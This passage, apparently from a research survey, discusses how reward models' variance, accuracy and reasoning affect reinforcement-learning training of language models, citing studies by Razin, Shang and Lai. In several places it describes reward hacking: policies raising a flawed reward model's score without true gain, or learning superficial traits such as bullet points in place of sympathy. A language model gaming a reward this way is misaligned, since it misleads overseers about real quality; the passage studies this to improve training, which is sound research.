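With a step size of 1, one step with model Y improves the policy about 57 times as much as one with model X. Training with either model would eventually lead the policy to give the good answer. If model Y had ranked the poor answer higher, its high variance would have made the policy get worse faster.

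Multiplying X's rewards by 100 would solve the problem in this example. Researchers often bring all reward models to a common scale first, but this doesn't always help. If X also gives a reward of −1 to an absurd answer that the policy almost never writes, its rewards span a normal range, but the three likely answers are still nearly tied. For the same reason, different policies can learn at different speeds from the same reward model.

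Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal, because the method depends only on how the reward ranks the responses.

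They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model as the true reward. Five of their six reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and existing answers by other models. The sixth was the true reward with its differences reduced. Four of the six are shown here:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Accuracy, existing answers |
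|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| trained on existing answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| perfect order, reduced differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on existing answers and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

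The negative correlations partly reflect the design, because including a deliberately flattened perfect reward in a set of only six will make accuracy look like a poor predictor. The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. With longer training on the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy was inaccurate. Training against it raised its own reward the most, without a matching gain in true reward.

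Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with high accuracy on existing answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training the policy. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. The results probably differ because the reward models varied in different ways. Reversed training labels lower accuracy on all kinds of answers, so the drop shows up on almost any test set. When a reward model hasn't been trained on the policy's own answers, the resulting weakness shows up only in tests on those answers.

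### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues go a step further and argue that some errors in a reward model help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 30%, and all other answers have −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simple policy described above, the push towards each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average:

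| Reward for the mediocre answer | Push towards the best answer | Push towards the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 |
| −1 (wrong) | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 | 0.30 × −0.02 = −0.006 |

With the correct reward, the policy first moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time, while with the wrong reward it moves straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough. The proof covers a simplified policy and a single prompt. The result also depends on how similar the answers are, because learning a mediocre answer can help if it resembles the best one.

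Errors on answers with below-average rewards usually do little harm, because training makes those answers less likely anyway. This suggests a modified score, *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts a case as correct if each rejected answer's reward is below the preferred answer's or below the policy's average. For example, if the preferred answer gets 0.2, the rejected one gets 0.3 and the policy's average reward is 0.5, the case is an error under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy.

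Shang and colleagues trained four language models on each of 13 reward models and again used another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true reward. But neither score's correlation with the gain was above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy is likely to write did not consistently help. These results are the strongest recent evidence against choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning by accuracy alone, because the 13 models were public and had a wide range of benchmark scores.

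*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When the goal is to satisfy individual users, it finds that its scores correlate significantly better with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. It criticises earlier comparisons for judging the results by general criteria not tailored to the task. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using the same kind of preference in the test and the final evaluation, as with the votes in PPE.

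### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasons, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Training the same language model with either one steadily raised the reward. The language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

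To look for the cause, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasons behind each correct choice with a set of reference reasons. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the better answer is the more sympathetic one. A reward model can choose it because it uses bullet points. This table gives the accuracy of both models and the share of correct choices with unsound reasons:

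| Benchmark | RRM-32B: accuracy | RRM-32B: unsound | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 36.7% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 62.4% | 65.2% | 36.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 59.0% | 74.1% | 40.0% |

A language model can learn to add bullet points much more easily than it can learn sympathy, which would explain the collapse. Two reward models are too few to establish this, because they also differ in size and training. The second half of the study provides better evidence. Lai and colleagues trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct choices, and language models trained with these reward models did better than those trained with reward models that had learned only from the choices.

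The measure depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons, judged agreement with them and had the lowest share of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against human ones, but it would still be worth repeating the test with a different judge. The score also applies only to reward models that write out their reasons, so it can't be used to detect the same fault in one that outputs a single number.
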